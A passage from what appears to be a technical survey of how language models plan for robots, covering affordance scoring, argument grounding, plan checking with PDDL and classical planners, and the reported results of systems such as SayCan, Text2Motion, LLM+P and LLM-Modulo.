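| Generation, matched to the nearest skill | 74% | not measured |

The planner did about as well in the real kitchen as in the mock one, but the executor did worse. About one correct plan in eight failed during execution in the mock kitchen, compared with one in four in the real one.

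The bottom two rows show that, without affordance scores, scoring did worse than letting the model write freely and matching the result to a skill. So SayCan's benefit came from knowing what the robot could do at that moment, and scoring was useful mainly because it gave the system a number to multiply by the affordance score. The difference was clearest on 11 instructions whose right answer depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 7 of them correctly, and the version without affordance scores planned 2.

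The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors and the affordance scores caused the other 35%. The model's usual error on long requests was choosing "done" too early, for instance after bringing the first of two objects. It also struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". When the researchers replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model, correct plans fell to 70% and successful executions to 61%, so the robot performed better with the better language model. Both models are from 2022 or earlier, so the 65% figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would be at fault.

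A second test, with drawers, showed that better planning can't make up for weak skills. The researchers added skills for going to, opening and closing a drawer, along with affordance scores and an example for the prompt. On 21 requests, such as restocking the drawer with drinks, every plan was correct but the robot completed only 33%. The failures came from chaining the movements, because a one-armed robot needs a long sequence of them to take something out of a drawer and close it again.

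### Problems with the probabilities

A label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which is below 1, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, encountered this problem in Overcooked, where the options include "pick up the tomato" and "serve the dish". Suppose the model gives each word of the longer label a probability of 0.55 and each word of the shorter one 0.50. The longer label's probability is then about 0.09 (0.55⁴), lower than the shorter one's 0.13 (0.50³), even though each of its words is more probable.

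The obvious correction is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens, but this overcorrects. The model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first piece usually has a probability below 20%, but once it appears, the second is 90% to 99% certain. Counting it as a separate token therefore raises the average without adding any information. Tan and colleagues divide by the number of words instead:

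score = log P(label) / number of words

Other details of wording also affect a skill's probability. Dropping the article, as in "pick up tomato", makes "tomato" extremely improbable, because well-edited English rarely reads that way. Mentioning an object in the scene description raises the probability of every skill that involves it. The choice of worked examples in the prompt also has a large effect. In *LoTa-Bench*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave a 13-billion-parameter model different random sets of 12 examples, and its success rate on household tasks ranged from 10% to 18%.

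Scoring is also slow, since the model has to process every label at every step. LoTa-Bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a simulated home against the goal, has 214 skills in one of its two simulators and about 350 in the other. To save time, Choi and colleagues used constrained decoding, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time and the system allows only tokens that continue a permitted label. After "pick up the", for example, the next word must name an object that the robot can pick up. On one set of tasks, this cut the running time from 27 hours to under an hour and a half, with slightly better results. Constrained decoding can choose a different label than scoring would, because a likely first word can lead into a label that is unlikely as a whole.

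Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which many current models don't provide. Choi and colleagues could not constrain GPT-4's tokens, so they listed the skills in its prompt and asked for a plan. In *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents*, Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin (2023) instead gave GPT-3.5 the goal and the last two actions, asked it a yes-or-no question about each skill, and counted yes as 1 and no as 0. This works with any model that can answer a question, but it can't rank two skills that both get a yes.

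The affordance scores also take work to produce, because someone has to collect successes and failures for every skill. Ahn and colleagues had no such data for a public tabletop version of SayCan and used an object detector in place of a trained score. This takes far less work, but a detector can only show that a block is present, not that the gripper can lift it.

### Looking beyond the next step

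SayCan picks the highest-scoring next skill without considering how it affects later steps. Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a mug in a closed drawer. Picking up the mug is relevant and easy, so it may well outscore opening the drawer. The robot then has no free hand to open the drawer and must put the mug down again.

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) adds a third factor to the product, an estimate of how close a step brings the robot to the goal. It learns this estimate from a few hundred expert plans for each environment. In training, the last step of a plan scores 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, where δ is below 1. Steps from unrelated plans score 0. *SayCanPay* also searches over several plans at once, using a beam search that keeps the three best partial plans, extends each with about six possible next steps, keeps the best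 three results, and repeats until the plans are complete.

The table gives results for Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, using the beam search. Each figure is the number of plans out of 100. "Shortest" means the plan reached the goal in as few steps as the expert's.

| Task | Measure | Language model only | With affordance | With affordance and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching an object through locked doors | reached goal | 72 | 94 | 94 |
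| | shortest | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| Putting blocks in matching bowls | reached goal | 52 | 52 | 56 |
| | shortest | 38 | 42 | 56 |

The payoff estimate did little for success but made plans shorter. The search helped more on some tasks. In a variant of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a careless move adds several more, the affordance version succeeded 48 times when it committed to one step at a time and 68 times with beam search.

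The trained estimates lowered success rates in unfamiliar situations. When the researchers changed the colours and the number of blocks, Vicuna alone still solved 30 of 100 bowl tasks with beam search, but adding the affordance estimate cut this to 10 and adding the payoff estimate cut it to 6. The estimates came from small networks trained only on the original blocks, and they displaced better choices by the language model. Results also depend on which steps the language model suggests, because scoring can only select from those. When Hazra and colleagues replaced the model with an oracle that always included the right step among its suggestions, Hanoi successes rose from 50 to 92, with both estimates in place and no beam search.

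Another approach is to have the model reason in words before it chooses. Ahn and colleagues tried this with SayCan: PaLM first wrote an explanation, and then the skills were scored with that explanation in the prompt. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM wrote that it would bring the lime soda, which made "find a lime soda" an easy choice. This helped with negation, which the plain version had failed to handle, although the researchers published successful examples and not a success rate. Unlike SayCanPay's estimates, written reasoning needs no training data from the robot's surroundings, but it can draw only on information about them that is in the prompt.

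### One step at a time, or the whole plan

A planner that chooses one skill at a time can use the robot's latest observations, but it must call the model before every skill and can fail to plan ahead. For example, it may have the robot pick up an object before opening a drawer, which the robot then can't open because its gripper is full. A planner that writes the whole plan in advance can put opening the drawer first, but it must assume what the robot will find inside.

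The published comparisons don't establish whether choosing from permitted skills works better than writing whole plans freely, because other factors also vary. In LoTa-Bench, GPT-3 chose one skill at a time from the permitted labels and completed 21% of the tasks in the first simulator, while GPT-4 wrote whole plans without that constraint and completed 40%. In the second simulator, where most tasks involve moving several objects, GPT-3 achieved 41% of the subgoals and GPT-4 achieved 34%. GPT-4 was the stronger model but had the looser format, so either the model or the format could explain the differences.

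Of 162 tasks that GPT-3 failed in the first simulator, about 60% failed because it chose the wrong action or object, such as picking up a tomato that needed slicing. Another 13% failed because it told the robot to reach for something the robot couldn't see, such as an object in a closed drawer, and 9% because it ignored physical limits, such as by telling the robot to put something down on a full table. Affordance scores, which this planner lacked, might have caught many of the failures in the last two groups but would have caught few in the first.

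Choosing skills one at a time also makes it possible to tell the model when one fails. Choi and colleagues added a note to the prompt after each failed skill, explaining, for instance, that the object was inside a container. With these notes, a 70-billion-parameter model completed 50 of 208 tasks instead of 45, but a 13-billion-parameter model fell from 44 to 37. Differences this small could be due to chance, though the smaller model may have been unable to interpret the notes.

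Many recent systems combine the two approaches. *GraphThink* (2026) first uses a graph of the task to write a complete plan, and then revises the plan only when a skill fails or a check at the end of a subtask finds a problem.

### Splitting the job for small models

Long plans are especially hard for models small enough to run on the robot itself. Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *HELP*, published in December 2025, divide the work between two prompts to the same model, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters. Told to put the clothes from the floor into the drawer, their system proceeds as follows:

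1. A helper prompt works out that the robot needs to look for "clothes", and a vision module returns a list of what is there, perhaps a shirt and a pair of jeans.
2. The high-level planner splits the request into simple sentences, one for the shirt and one for the jeans.
3. The low-level planner turns each sentence into a few calls to the skills `move_to`, `pick_up` and `put`.

The low-level planner never has to write more than a few lines at a time, however long the request. The researchers tested this on plans of 2 to 16 steps, with 200 plans of each length. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, writing each plan all at once, handled up to 12 steps but got only 39% of the 16-step plans exactly right, partly because it made up object names. HELP's accuracy declined only slightly with length.

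The test suited HELP because every long task was a series of separate pick-and-place tasks, which are easy to split, and a plan counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. A task in which an early step constrains a later one would be harder to split. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025 and is much less capable than the models of late 2026, so the case for splitting is strongest when a robot has to use a small model.

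HELP was also tested on ALFRED, the set of household tasks that LoTa-Bench uses in its first simulator. The 7-billion-parameter version got 35% of plans exactly right, and 64% when it could replace each object name with the closest name among the objects present. Huang and colleagues had used the same remedy in 2022. ProgPrompt scored 12% with the same model.

On a real wheeled robot with an arm, HELP completed 12 of 15 tasks. It failed when the robot didn't find an object, missed a grasp or dropped what it was carrying, and the system had no way to recover. Before planning, HELP used another prompt to judge whether the robot could do the task at all, and it judged 77% of 200 test commands correctly. One of its mistakes was accepting a request to assemble a jigsaw puzzle.

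### Training the planner by reward

All these planners try to steer a language model without changing its weights. The alternative is to train the model by letting it act, rewarding it when it reaches the goal, and adjusting its probabilities accordingly. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second output of the network estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. PPO makes an action more probable in similar situations if it turns out better than that estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. It limits the size of each change so that one lucky episode can't undo what the model has already learned.

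*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac et al., 2023) applied PPO to Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, in a text version of a grid world. The method, GLAM, scores actions as SayCan does but without affordance scores, since the model is meant to learn from experience which actions work. The actions were single moves such as "turn left", so the model also served as the executor. Its earlier language training made learning much faster. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps, while the same network without that training was still below 20% after 1.5 million.

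Tan and colleagues' system, TWOSOME, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to choose among skills such as "walk to the living room". Most of the model stays frozen, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO adjusts only about 4 million added parameters. In Overcooked, the model needed 10,000 samples to learn the best strategy for making a tomato salad and 80,000 for a harder salad. An ordinary agent trained from scratch took more than 500,000 steps on the harder salad and learned a worse strategy.

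In one household task, the agent has to bring chips and milk to the sofa, then put something down to free a hand before it can turn on the television. Rewarding the model after it acts can teach it to plan ahead in this way, which a one-step affordance score can't do. Surprisingly, a model trained only to heat up a pancake succeeded at the television task 97% of the time, while the untrained model rarely did. The training barely lowered the model's scores on general language tests.

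How well such training transfers depends on what changes. TWOSOME's new tasks used the same simulator and the same style of label. When Carta and colleagues replaced the names of actions with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success dropped by 87%, to 12%. Replacing the names of objects with invented words reduced it by only 13%. The model had learned to use particular phrases, so renaming a skill after training could make the planner fail even if the skill itself still worked.

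Training on examples of correct plans has a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues used it to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score on LoTa-Bench's first simulator from 14% to 60%. In the second simulator, which has different tasks and skills, training on the first lowered a model's score from 32% to 10%.

Training a large model by reward also takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training a small agent from scratch is far faster and takes less computation, even if it needs more attempts, because their method must score every permitted skill before each decision. Prakash and colleagues avoid most of this computation by training a small network to choose the skills and using GPT-3.5 only to guide the training. GPT-3.5's yes-or-no answers strongly influence the network's choices at first, but this influence gradually falls to zero, so the finished planner needs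 no language model. In a grid world, it did about as well as a version that relied on GPT-3.5 throughout. However, it loses the main attraction of a language model, the ability to handle requests it wasn't trained for.

More recent work trains the model's reasoning as well as its choice of skill. *RoboAgent* (2026) describes a line of research that uses reinforcement learning to get vision-language models to write out their reasoning before each action. A single reward at the end of a long task gives little indication of which step in the reasoning was wrong, so RoboAgent breaks planning into a series of simpler questions about what the robot sees and trains the model on the intermediate answers too. MoMaStage, by contrast, leaves its vision-language model unchanged. It puts everything specific to the robot into the interface around the model, which a developer can edit when a skill changes,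 without retraining.

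## How objects, places and numbers are filled in

When the planner chooses `place`, the system must also determine which mug to place, on which shelf, and exactly where on that shelf. The language model rarely supplies all of these details itself.

### Three kinds of argument

| Kind of argument | Examples | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete reference | which mug, which tool | The language model, choosing from objects that a perception system has found |
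| Place | a room, a pixel in the camera image | The language model names the room and a map gives its position; a vision-language model marks the pixel |
| Continuous value | a hand pose, a force, a pulling distance | A sampler (a program that proposes many candidate values for testing), the executor, or sometimes the language model |

In *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023), a system for a robot arm, the language model writes `pull(blue box, hook)` without any numbers. A small network trained for the pulling skill proposes where to set the hook, in which direction to pull and how far.

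The language model does even less in *Plan-Seq-Learn*, by Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues. It names a region, such as "silver peg", and how the step should end, such as "place". A vision model outlines the peg in the image, and a depth camera gives its position in three dimensions. Inverse kinematics then calculates the joint angles that put the hand at a given pose, and these become the arm's target. A motion planner finds a collision-free path to that target, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning handles the contact itself, for which the plan specifies no forces.

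Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Long-horizon Locomotion and Manipulation on a Quadrupedal Robot with Large Language Models*, asked the language model for numbers separately from the plan. In one task, their robot dog has to push a box into place and climb on it to reach a light switch. They used separate GPT-4 prompts to sketch the plan, write a formula for each target position, and then turn both into code. The formulas use variables such as the height of a box, so the same program works for boxes of different sizes.

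Without the formula-writing prompt, success rates fell from between 53% and 75% to zero in three of the four tasks, and from 67% to 47% in the fourth. In one case, the code aimed the climb at the centre of a stair instead of its top surface and did not account for the robot's height. The researchers generated only three programs per task and ran each one 100 times, so a single bad formula could spoil a hundred runs. The zeros therefore show how much damage one wrong number can do, but they are a poor measure of how often GPT-4 makes such errors.

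### Lists, scene graphs and image points

The simplest form of grounding is a list of objects in the prompt. Lin and colleagues list the names of the objects and relations between them, such as `on(yellow box, table)`. Hand-written tests derive these relations from known positions. A box counts as on the table, for instance, if it is higher than the table, the two overlap, and the robot isn't holding the box. A list like this omits distances, and in three of the six test tasks it didn't show whether a box was within reach.

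A list of everything in an office building would be very long. Rana, Haviland and colleagues, in *SayPlan*, use a 3D scene graph instead, a map whose nodes stand for floors, rooms, fixed equipment and movable objects. The node for a coffee machine records that it is in the kitchen, that it is off, that the robot can turn it on, and its position as three coordinates. The language model refers to the machine by name, and the graph supplies the coordinates. A request for coffee goes through these steps:

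1. A program hides everything except the top level of the graph. For the office in the experiments, this cut the description from 6,731 tokens to 878.
2. GPT-4 opens the nodes that look relevant, such as the kitchen, and closes any that turn out not to be.
3. GPT-4 writes a plan with steps such as `goto(kitchen)` and `pickup(mug)`.
4. A standard shortest-path algorithm adds the positions that the robot must pass through on the way.
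5. A simulator checks the plan against the graph and returns any errors to GPT-4.

SayPlan tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on graphs of a 37-room office and a 28-room house. GPT-4 found the part of the graph it needed in 87% of simple searches and 73% of complex ones, while GPT-3.5 almost always failed. GPT-4 consistently failed on requests with a negation, such as finding an office without a cabinet, and had trouble counting and comparing distances. SayPlan needs a finished graph before it starts, but *SayNav* builds one while the robot explores.

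Some places have no name, such as a clear patch of table. *Point What You Mean* (2025) treats a spot on a plain surface as something that words can't single out, and gives the robot a visual indication of the target as part of the instruction. A vision-language model can also mark the pixel itself. To turn a pixel into a position, the robot needs the depth at that pixel and the camera's focal length f, measured in pixels. A pixel that lies u pixels to the right of the image centre, at depth Z, is at a sideways distance of

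X = u · Z / f

With u = 200, Z = 0.90 m and f = 600, the point is 0.30 m to the right of the camera's axis. The same calculation gives the vertical distance, and the robot then converts the result from the camera's coordinates to its own.

Rounding coordinates is rarely the main source of error. The pointing model developed in *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) writes each coordinate as one of 1,000 special tokens. If the image covers a metre of table, neighbouring values are about a millimetre apart, so rounding causes a far smaller error than pointing to the wrong object would.

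A single point also suits some skills better than others. A mug can stand almost anywhere on a clear patch of shelf, but the robot should pick it up by a part it can grip. *Pointing-VLA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a point for placing and, for picking, a heatmap that marks the parts of the object that suit the action.

### Wrong objects, old positions and mixed-up sides

An invented object is the easiest error to catch, because its name matches nothing in the list or graph. Dalal and colleagues delete any invented part of a plan, much as PLAP discards invalid lines. SayPlan instead returns the error to GPT-4 and asks for a new plan. Invented nodes still remained in 6.67% of tasks after up to five attempts.

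A check that an object exists won't catch a planner choosing the wrong one of two real mugs. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, studied requests that only make sense given earlier ones, such as a request for "my running shoes" in a simulated house with several pairs. With similar objects around, an agent based on GPT-5 reached the right one 25% of the time, and adding the raw record of earlier interactions to its prompt made no difference. Success rose to 37.5% when the system stored separate facts about each object and retrieved the relevant ones. All three scores are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests very few trials, and they reflect navigation failures as well as wrong choices of object.

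The same researchers tested cases where the facts change, for example when the user starts running in a different pair of shoes. GPT-5 succeeded 8% of the time with the raw record and 14% with the object memory. The object memory dates its entries so that newer ones can take priority.

Positions go out of date too. SayPlan assumes that objects stay where they were when the map was made, so if someone moves the mug, an otherwise correct plan can send the robot to a desk where the mug no longer is. ADM-Planner, the system with five coarse skills, keeps a record of object positions to deal with this.

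Left and right depend on the viewpoint. If a person sitting opposite the robot asks for the mug to go 20 cm to the left of the plate, the robot should put it 20 cm to the right of the plate from its own viewpoint. A camera facing the robot creates the same problem, because turning the viewpoint by 180° changes the sign of both horizontal coordinates. A robot that applies "left" in the camera image to its own coordinates will miss by 40 cm. Recording whose left is meant and converting all positions to one set of coordinates prevents this error. For a robot with several cameras, this includes recognising the same point in different images, which *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes as a gap in earlier research.

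### Why a sensible plan can be impossible

Suppose the robot is holding the correct mug and the next step in the plan is `place(mug, shelf)`. The arm can reach 0.80 m, but the chosen spot on the shelf is 1.15 m away. No set of joint angles puts the hand there, so `place` fails no matter how good the executor is.

The robot has to move its base first. If the base moves a distance d, the target is still at least 1.15 − d metres away, and this must be no more than 0.80 m:

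1.15 − d ≤ 0.80, so d ≥ 0.35 m

Moving exactly 0.35 m is enough only if the base heads straight for the target, and even then the arm is fully stretched, with little freedom to turn the hand. Half a metre would be more practical. The request to put the mug on the shelf includes none of this information, and a language model that sees only object names cannot work it out.

An early choice can also make a later step impossible. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a blue box is too far away for the arm to pick up without first using a hook. The order of skills is obvious: pick up the hook, pull the box closer, put down the hook, pick up the box. But if the robot grips the hook in the wrong place, the hook won't reach far enough to pull the box into range, and the problem doesn't appear until the robot starts to pull.

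### Choosing the arguments of a whole sequence together

Text2Motion avoids this trap by choosing all the continuous arguments before the robot moves. For a sequence of H skills with arguments θ₁ to θ_H, it looks for the values that maximise the expected value of

Q₁(s₁, θ₁) · Q₂(s₂, θ₂) · … · Q_H(s_H, θ_H)

Each Q is a success estimate like SayCan's affordance score, but it depends on the exact arguments θ as well as the state s. Only the first state is known, so another small network predicts the state after each skill.

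With invented numbers, the choice of grip might look like this:

| Grip on the hook | `pick(hook)` | `pull(box, hook)` | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the handle | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.196 |
| End of the handle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 |

A planner that considers one step at a time grips the middle of the handle because that is easier, but multiplying the estimates across steps favours gripping the end.

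Skills have too many possible arguments to test them all. Text2Motion starts with values from the skills' networks and tests 10,000 combinations. It keeps the ten with the highest estimated chance of success, samples another 10,000 around their average, and continues for ten rounds. The success estimates come from a million simulated attempts per skill.

The language model still chooses the skills. It first proposes five complete plans, and the system keeps those it predicts will reach the goal. If there are none, the system adds the next skill with the best combination of language-model score and estimated success, then has the model propose complete plans again from the predicted new state.

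Lin and colleagues compared Text2Motion with two planners that choose one skill at a time, modelled on SayCan and the related system Inner Monologue. Each method attempted six simulated tabletop tasks in ten random arrangements. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time and the other planners 13%, even though only the other planners could choose new skills after a failure.

Part of that difference comes from looking ahead when choosing skills. Two of the tasks show the effect of the arguments more clearly, because their instructions more or less spell out which skills to use. On these, the step-by-step planners completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals but never more than 20% of the tasks. They made progress, but their choices made the last steps impossible. Giving the Inner Monologue planner the changes in the objects' relations after each skill barely helped, because those relations don't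 include the geometry.

Checking complete plans wasn't enough either. In three tasks, the description didn't reveal what was in reach, so nothing prompted the language model to suggest the hook. A version that relied only on the model's complete plans found no workable plan 80% of the time in these tasks.

The method assumes that the robot has accurate information about which objects matter and where they are, and it needs accurate success estimates and predictions for every skill. This was manageable in simulation with only four skills and a few boxes, but it would be much harder in a cluttered kitchen. The language models date from 2022, but a better one would still need information such as the distance to the box.

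### Returning the failure, or translating the task

A language model can also choose the numbers and revise them when a motion planner reports why they don't work. In *LLM3*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo pack boxes into a basket with a simulated arm. For each box, the model writes the position and angle, as in `place(red_box, x=0.51, y=0.02, theta=0)`. The motion planner tries to find a path and reports that the position collides with a named object, that the arm can't reach it, or that it is fine. After a failure, the model writes an explanation and a new plan. For the mug and the shelf, the planner would report that the arm can't reach, but the model would have to calculate the missing 0.35 m from the positions in its prompt.

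These messages helped most when part of the basket was out of reach. With a medium-sized basket, success rose from 30% to 80% when the model revised its previous plan and to 70% when it started from scratch. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so the difference between revising and restarting is too small to show which works better. When revising, the model sometimes kept changing the position of the box that had failed, even though an earlier box was in the way.

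In another test, Wang and colleagues fixed the order of the skills and left only the positions to be chosen. Random sampling took an average of 109.6 tries to find workable positions for four boxes, compared with 10.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 7.9 for GPT-4 Turbo with the messages. Most of the gain came from the model's initial guesses. Random placement is a weak baseline, though, because even a simple rule for spacing out the boxes would avoid many collisions.

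Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoTAMP*, give the language model a narrower job. It translates the request into a formal language and leaves the rest to a task-and-motion planner. Suppose a robot must fetch a key before going through a door. The translation would be roughly

(¬enter(door) U enter(key)) ∧ F enter(goal)

Here U means "until" and F means "eventually", so the robot must stay out of the doorway until it has reached the key, and must reach the goal at some point. The full language can attach time limits to both operators. A program checks the formula's grammar, and GPT-4 checks whether the resulting route matches the original request and corrects the formula if it doesn't.

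The table shows how often each approach succeeded with GPT-4. In direct planning, GPT-4 lists the places to visit, and the same motion planner handles each leg of the trip separately.

| Task | Direct planning | AutoTAMP |
|---|---|---|
| House, no strict time limit | 90–92% | 82.5% |
| House, strict time limit | 45–49% | 82% |
| Collecting keys to open doors | 0% | 87.7% |

Translation is a disadvantage when the rooms can be visited in any order, because it adds a chance of error and the geometry is easy. It helps when the best order depends on distances or on which doors are locked. The two rounds of correction matter a great deal, since the score on the key task was 43% without them. All the tests involved moving around flat, fully known maps, and none required grasping. The 0% score also came from a 2023 model, and a current one might well collect the keys in the right order.

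### What has improved since 2025

Recent planning research examines the assumption that the robot already has a complete description of its surroundings. *UniPlan* (2026) combines vision-language planning for mobile robots with PDDL, the standard formal language for describing planning problems. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026) uses a language model to help estimate the parts of the world the robot can't observe.

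The evidence of progress is clearer for pointing. In December 2025, *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47% at locating a described object on one benchmark and 24% at finding a described free spot. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues reported average scores of 71.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 73.7% for GroundingPI across 34 benchmarks of locating things in images. These are different tests, so the scores don't measure the improvement directly. GroundingPI has only 4 billion parameters, which makes it easier to run on a robot many times during a task. Crowded scenes and tiny objects still cause errors, even for GPT-6 Astra.

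Better pointing also helps the executor. When Chen and colleagues passed Pointing-VLA's output to π0.5, a widely used VLA, π0.5's success rate on a real robot rose from 52.7% to 80.7%.

VLAs are less reliable when they have to work out the target from words alone. *Spa-Bench* (2026) tested five of them on a real robot arm in 2,892 trials, with instructions that depended on details such as relative size, counting or an object's place in a row. The VLAs could often make the required movement but didn't reliably apply it to the right object or place. If a planner tells a VLA to pick up "the second cup from the left", the VLA may therefore grasp the wrong cup. The VLA has less to misinterpret if the planner works out which cup is meant and sends a point in the image.

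## Checking a plan before the robot acts

A plan can name the right mug and the right shelf and still include a step that won't work. Software can catch many of these errors while the plan is only text. Fixing one then takes another call to the language model, and nothing gets broken. The table lists the usual checks from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones need more information, computation or human attention.

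| Check | What it needs | An error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Names and types | The skill library and a list of objects | `place(shelf, mug)`, with the arguments swapped |
| Preconditions | Facts about the scene, and each skill's preconditions and effects | Putting a mug into a closed cupboard |
| Simulation | A virtual copy of the scene | A stack of plates that topples when the robot lets go |
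| Classical planner | A formal description of the whole problem | A goal that no sequence of skills can reach |
| A person | Somebody's time | A good plan for the wrong bowl |

### Names, types and preconditions

PLAP's parser checks names and types, and discards lines with unknown skills or invalid arguments. It checks each line separately, so it accepts steps that are individually valid but in an impossible order.

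A precondition test follows the whole plan. It starts from a symbolic state, which is a list of facts about the scene, and looks up the preconditions of the first skill. If they hold, it updates the facts with the skill's effects and goes on to the next skill. Suppose a one-armed robot is standing at a table with a mug on it, the cupboard is closed, and the planner writes this:

```
pick(mug)                  passes
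goto(cupboard)             passes
place_in(mug, cupboard)    fails: open(cupboard) is false
```

`place_in` requires the robot to be at the cupboard with the mug in its gripper and the door open. No earlier step opens the door, so the program rejects the plan and sends the missing fact back to the language model. Adding `open(cupboard)` just before the last line doesn't help, because the gripper is already full. The plan passes if the robot opens the cupboard before fetching the mug.

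Early language models often made such mistakes. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rearrange a stack of five blocks, where each block could hold only one other. The fourth step of GPT-4's plan placed a block on one that already held another. In a bartending task, GPT-4 reused shot glasses without cleaning them.

The test depends on accurate facts and complete rules. If someone closes the cupboard after the robot last looked, the stored state still lists it as open and the faulty plan passes. The test also misses any condition that nobody wrote down, such as the cupboard being full. It doesn't check geometry, such as whether the arm can reach, but methods such as Text2Motion's do.

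### Simulation

A simulator carries out the plan in a virtual copy of the scene. It can reveal consequences that nobody listed as preconditions, but only those it models. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, ran household plans in the AI2-THOR simulator, which can't represent an object as wet and so can't confirm that a robot has watered a plant. Its physics is also unstable, so correct plans sometimes fail because of accidental collisions. To work around both problems, the researchers also had GPT-4 judge the plans from their text, and its verdicts matched those of human raters about 91% of the time. *IS-Bench* (2025), another household test, simulates only the changes that the robot causes, so it leaves out events such as a child walking into the kitchen while the stove is on.

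### LLM+P: leaving the search to a classical planner

Precondition tests and simulators can rule out a plan but can't produce a better one. A classical planner such as STRIPS can, but it needs a description of the problem in a formal language. Liu and colleagues used the language model to write that description.

Their system, LLM+P, uses the planning language PDDL, which splits the description into two files. The domain file holds the rules that stay the same from one request to the next, including every action's preconditions and effects. A simplified entry for the cupboard might be:

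```
(:action place-in
  :parameters (?o - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (robot-at ?c) (open ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?o ?c) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?o))))
```

The problem file gives the objects, the initial facts and the goal for one request:

```
(:objects mug - item  cupboard - container  table - surface)
(:init (robot-at table) (on mug table) (hand-empty))
(:goal (in mug cupboard))
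```

PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial list as false, so this file describes a closed cupboard. LLM+P then works as follows:

1. A person writes the domain file once.
2. The language model reads a request in English, along with one worked example from the same domain, and writes the problem file.
3. A classical planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan.
4. The model translates the plan back into English, or the system passes it to the robot's skills.

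Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on seven sets of 20 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest. For both columns, GPT-4 received a worked example.

| Problems | GPT-4 writes the plan | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Rearranging blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
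| Storing crates with hoists | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers from blocks | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |

LLM+P solved an average of 69% of the problems, compared with 17% for GPT-4 alone. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved none. In one of those failed attempts, GPT-4 used a term that wasn't in the domain file and omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

Most of LLM+P's failures came from mistakes like these in the problem file. In the tile problems, for instance, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, so no plan existed. An unsolvable file is easy to notice, but a file that wrongly lists `(open cupboard)` is worse because the classical planner would return the faulty three-step plan from earlier, with a guarantee that holds only if the cupboard is already open.

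A classical planner can also find the most efficient plan. In a home demonstration, a robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. GPT-4's own plan delivered the bottle and then went back for the can, for a total travel cost of 31. LLM+P, which uses a classical planner, reduced this to 22 by having the robot put the bottle down on the way, throw away the can and pick the bottle up again.

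### Kambhampati's argument and LLM-Modulo

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, became the best-known critic of the idea that language models can plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that these models are good at recalling what plans tend to look like but can't reliably put together steps that affect one another. A model's wedding plan can seem sensible because nobody executes it line by line. They also point out that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, whereas a search should take longer on harder problems.

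Their evidence came largely from PlanBench, a set of planning problems they had built. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Of the models available in early 2024, Claude 3 Opus did best at rearranging blocks, solving 59% of 600 problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a classical planner, no model solved more than about 4%. The drop suggested that the models were retrieving familiar plans.

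Asking a model to check its own work didn't help either. In a test on colouring graphs so that no two connected points share a colour, GPT-4 was as bad at verifying answers as at producing them. Self-checking made its results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues thought that systems like LLM+P made too little use of the model, which served only as a translator. In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes complete plans and external critics test them. Hard critics check correctness. Examples are a simulator and VAL, a program that steps through a plan and tests it against a PDDL domain. Soft critics judge matters of preference, such as whether the robot should leave the cupboard door open, and may be language models. If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the executor. Otherwise, a controller combines the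 objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. An objection can simply reject the plan, list its errors or suggest a repair.

People help write the domain rules and clarify the request, but they do not take part in the loop of generating and checking plans. This is because someone who keeps prompting the model until a plan looks right may be supplying the answer without realising it.

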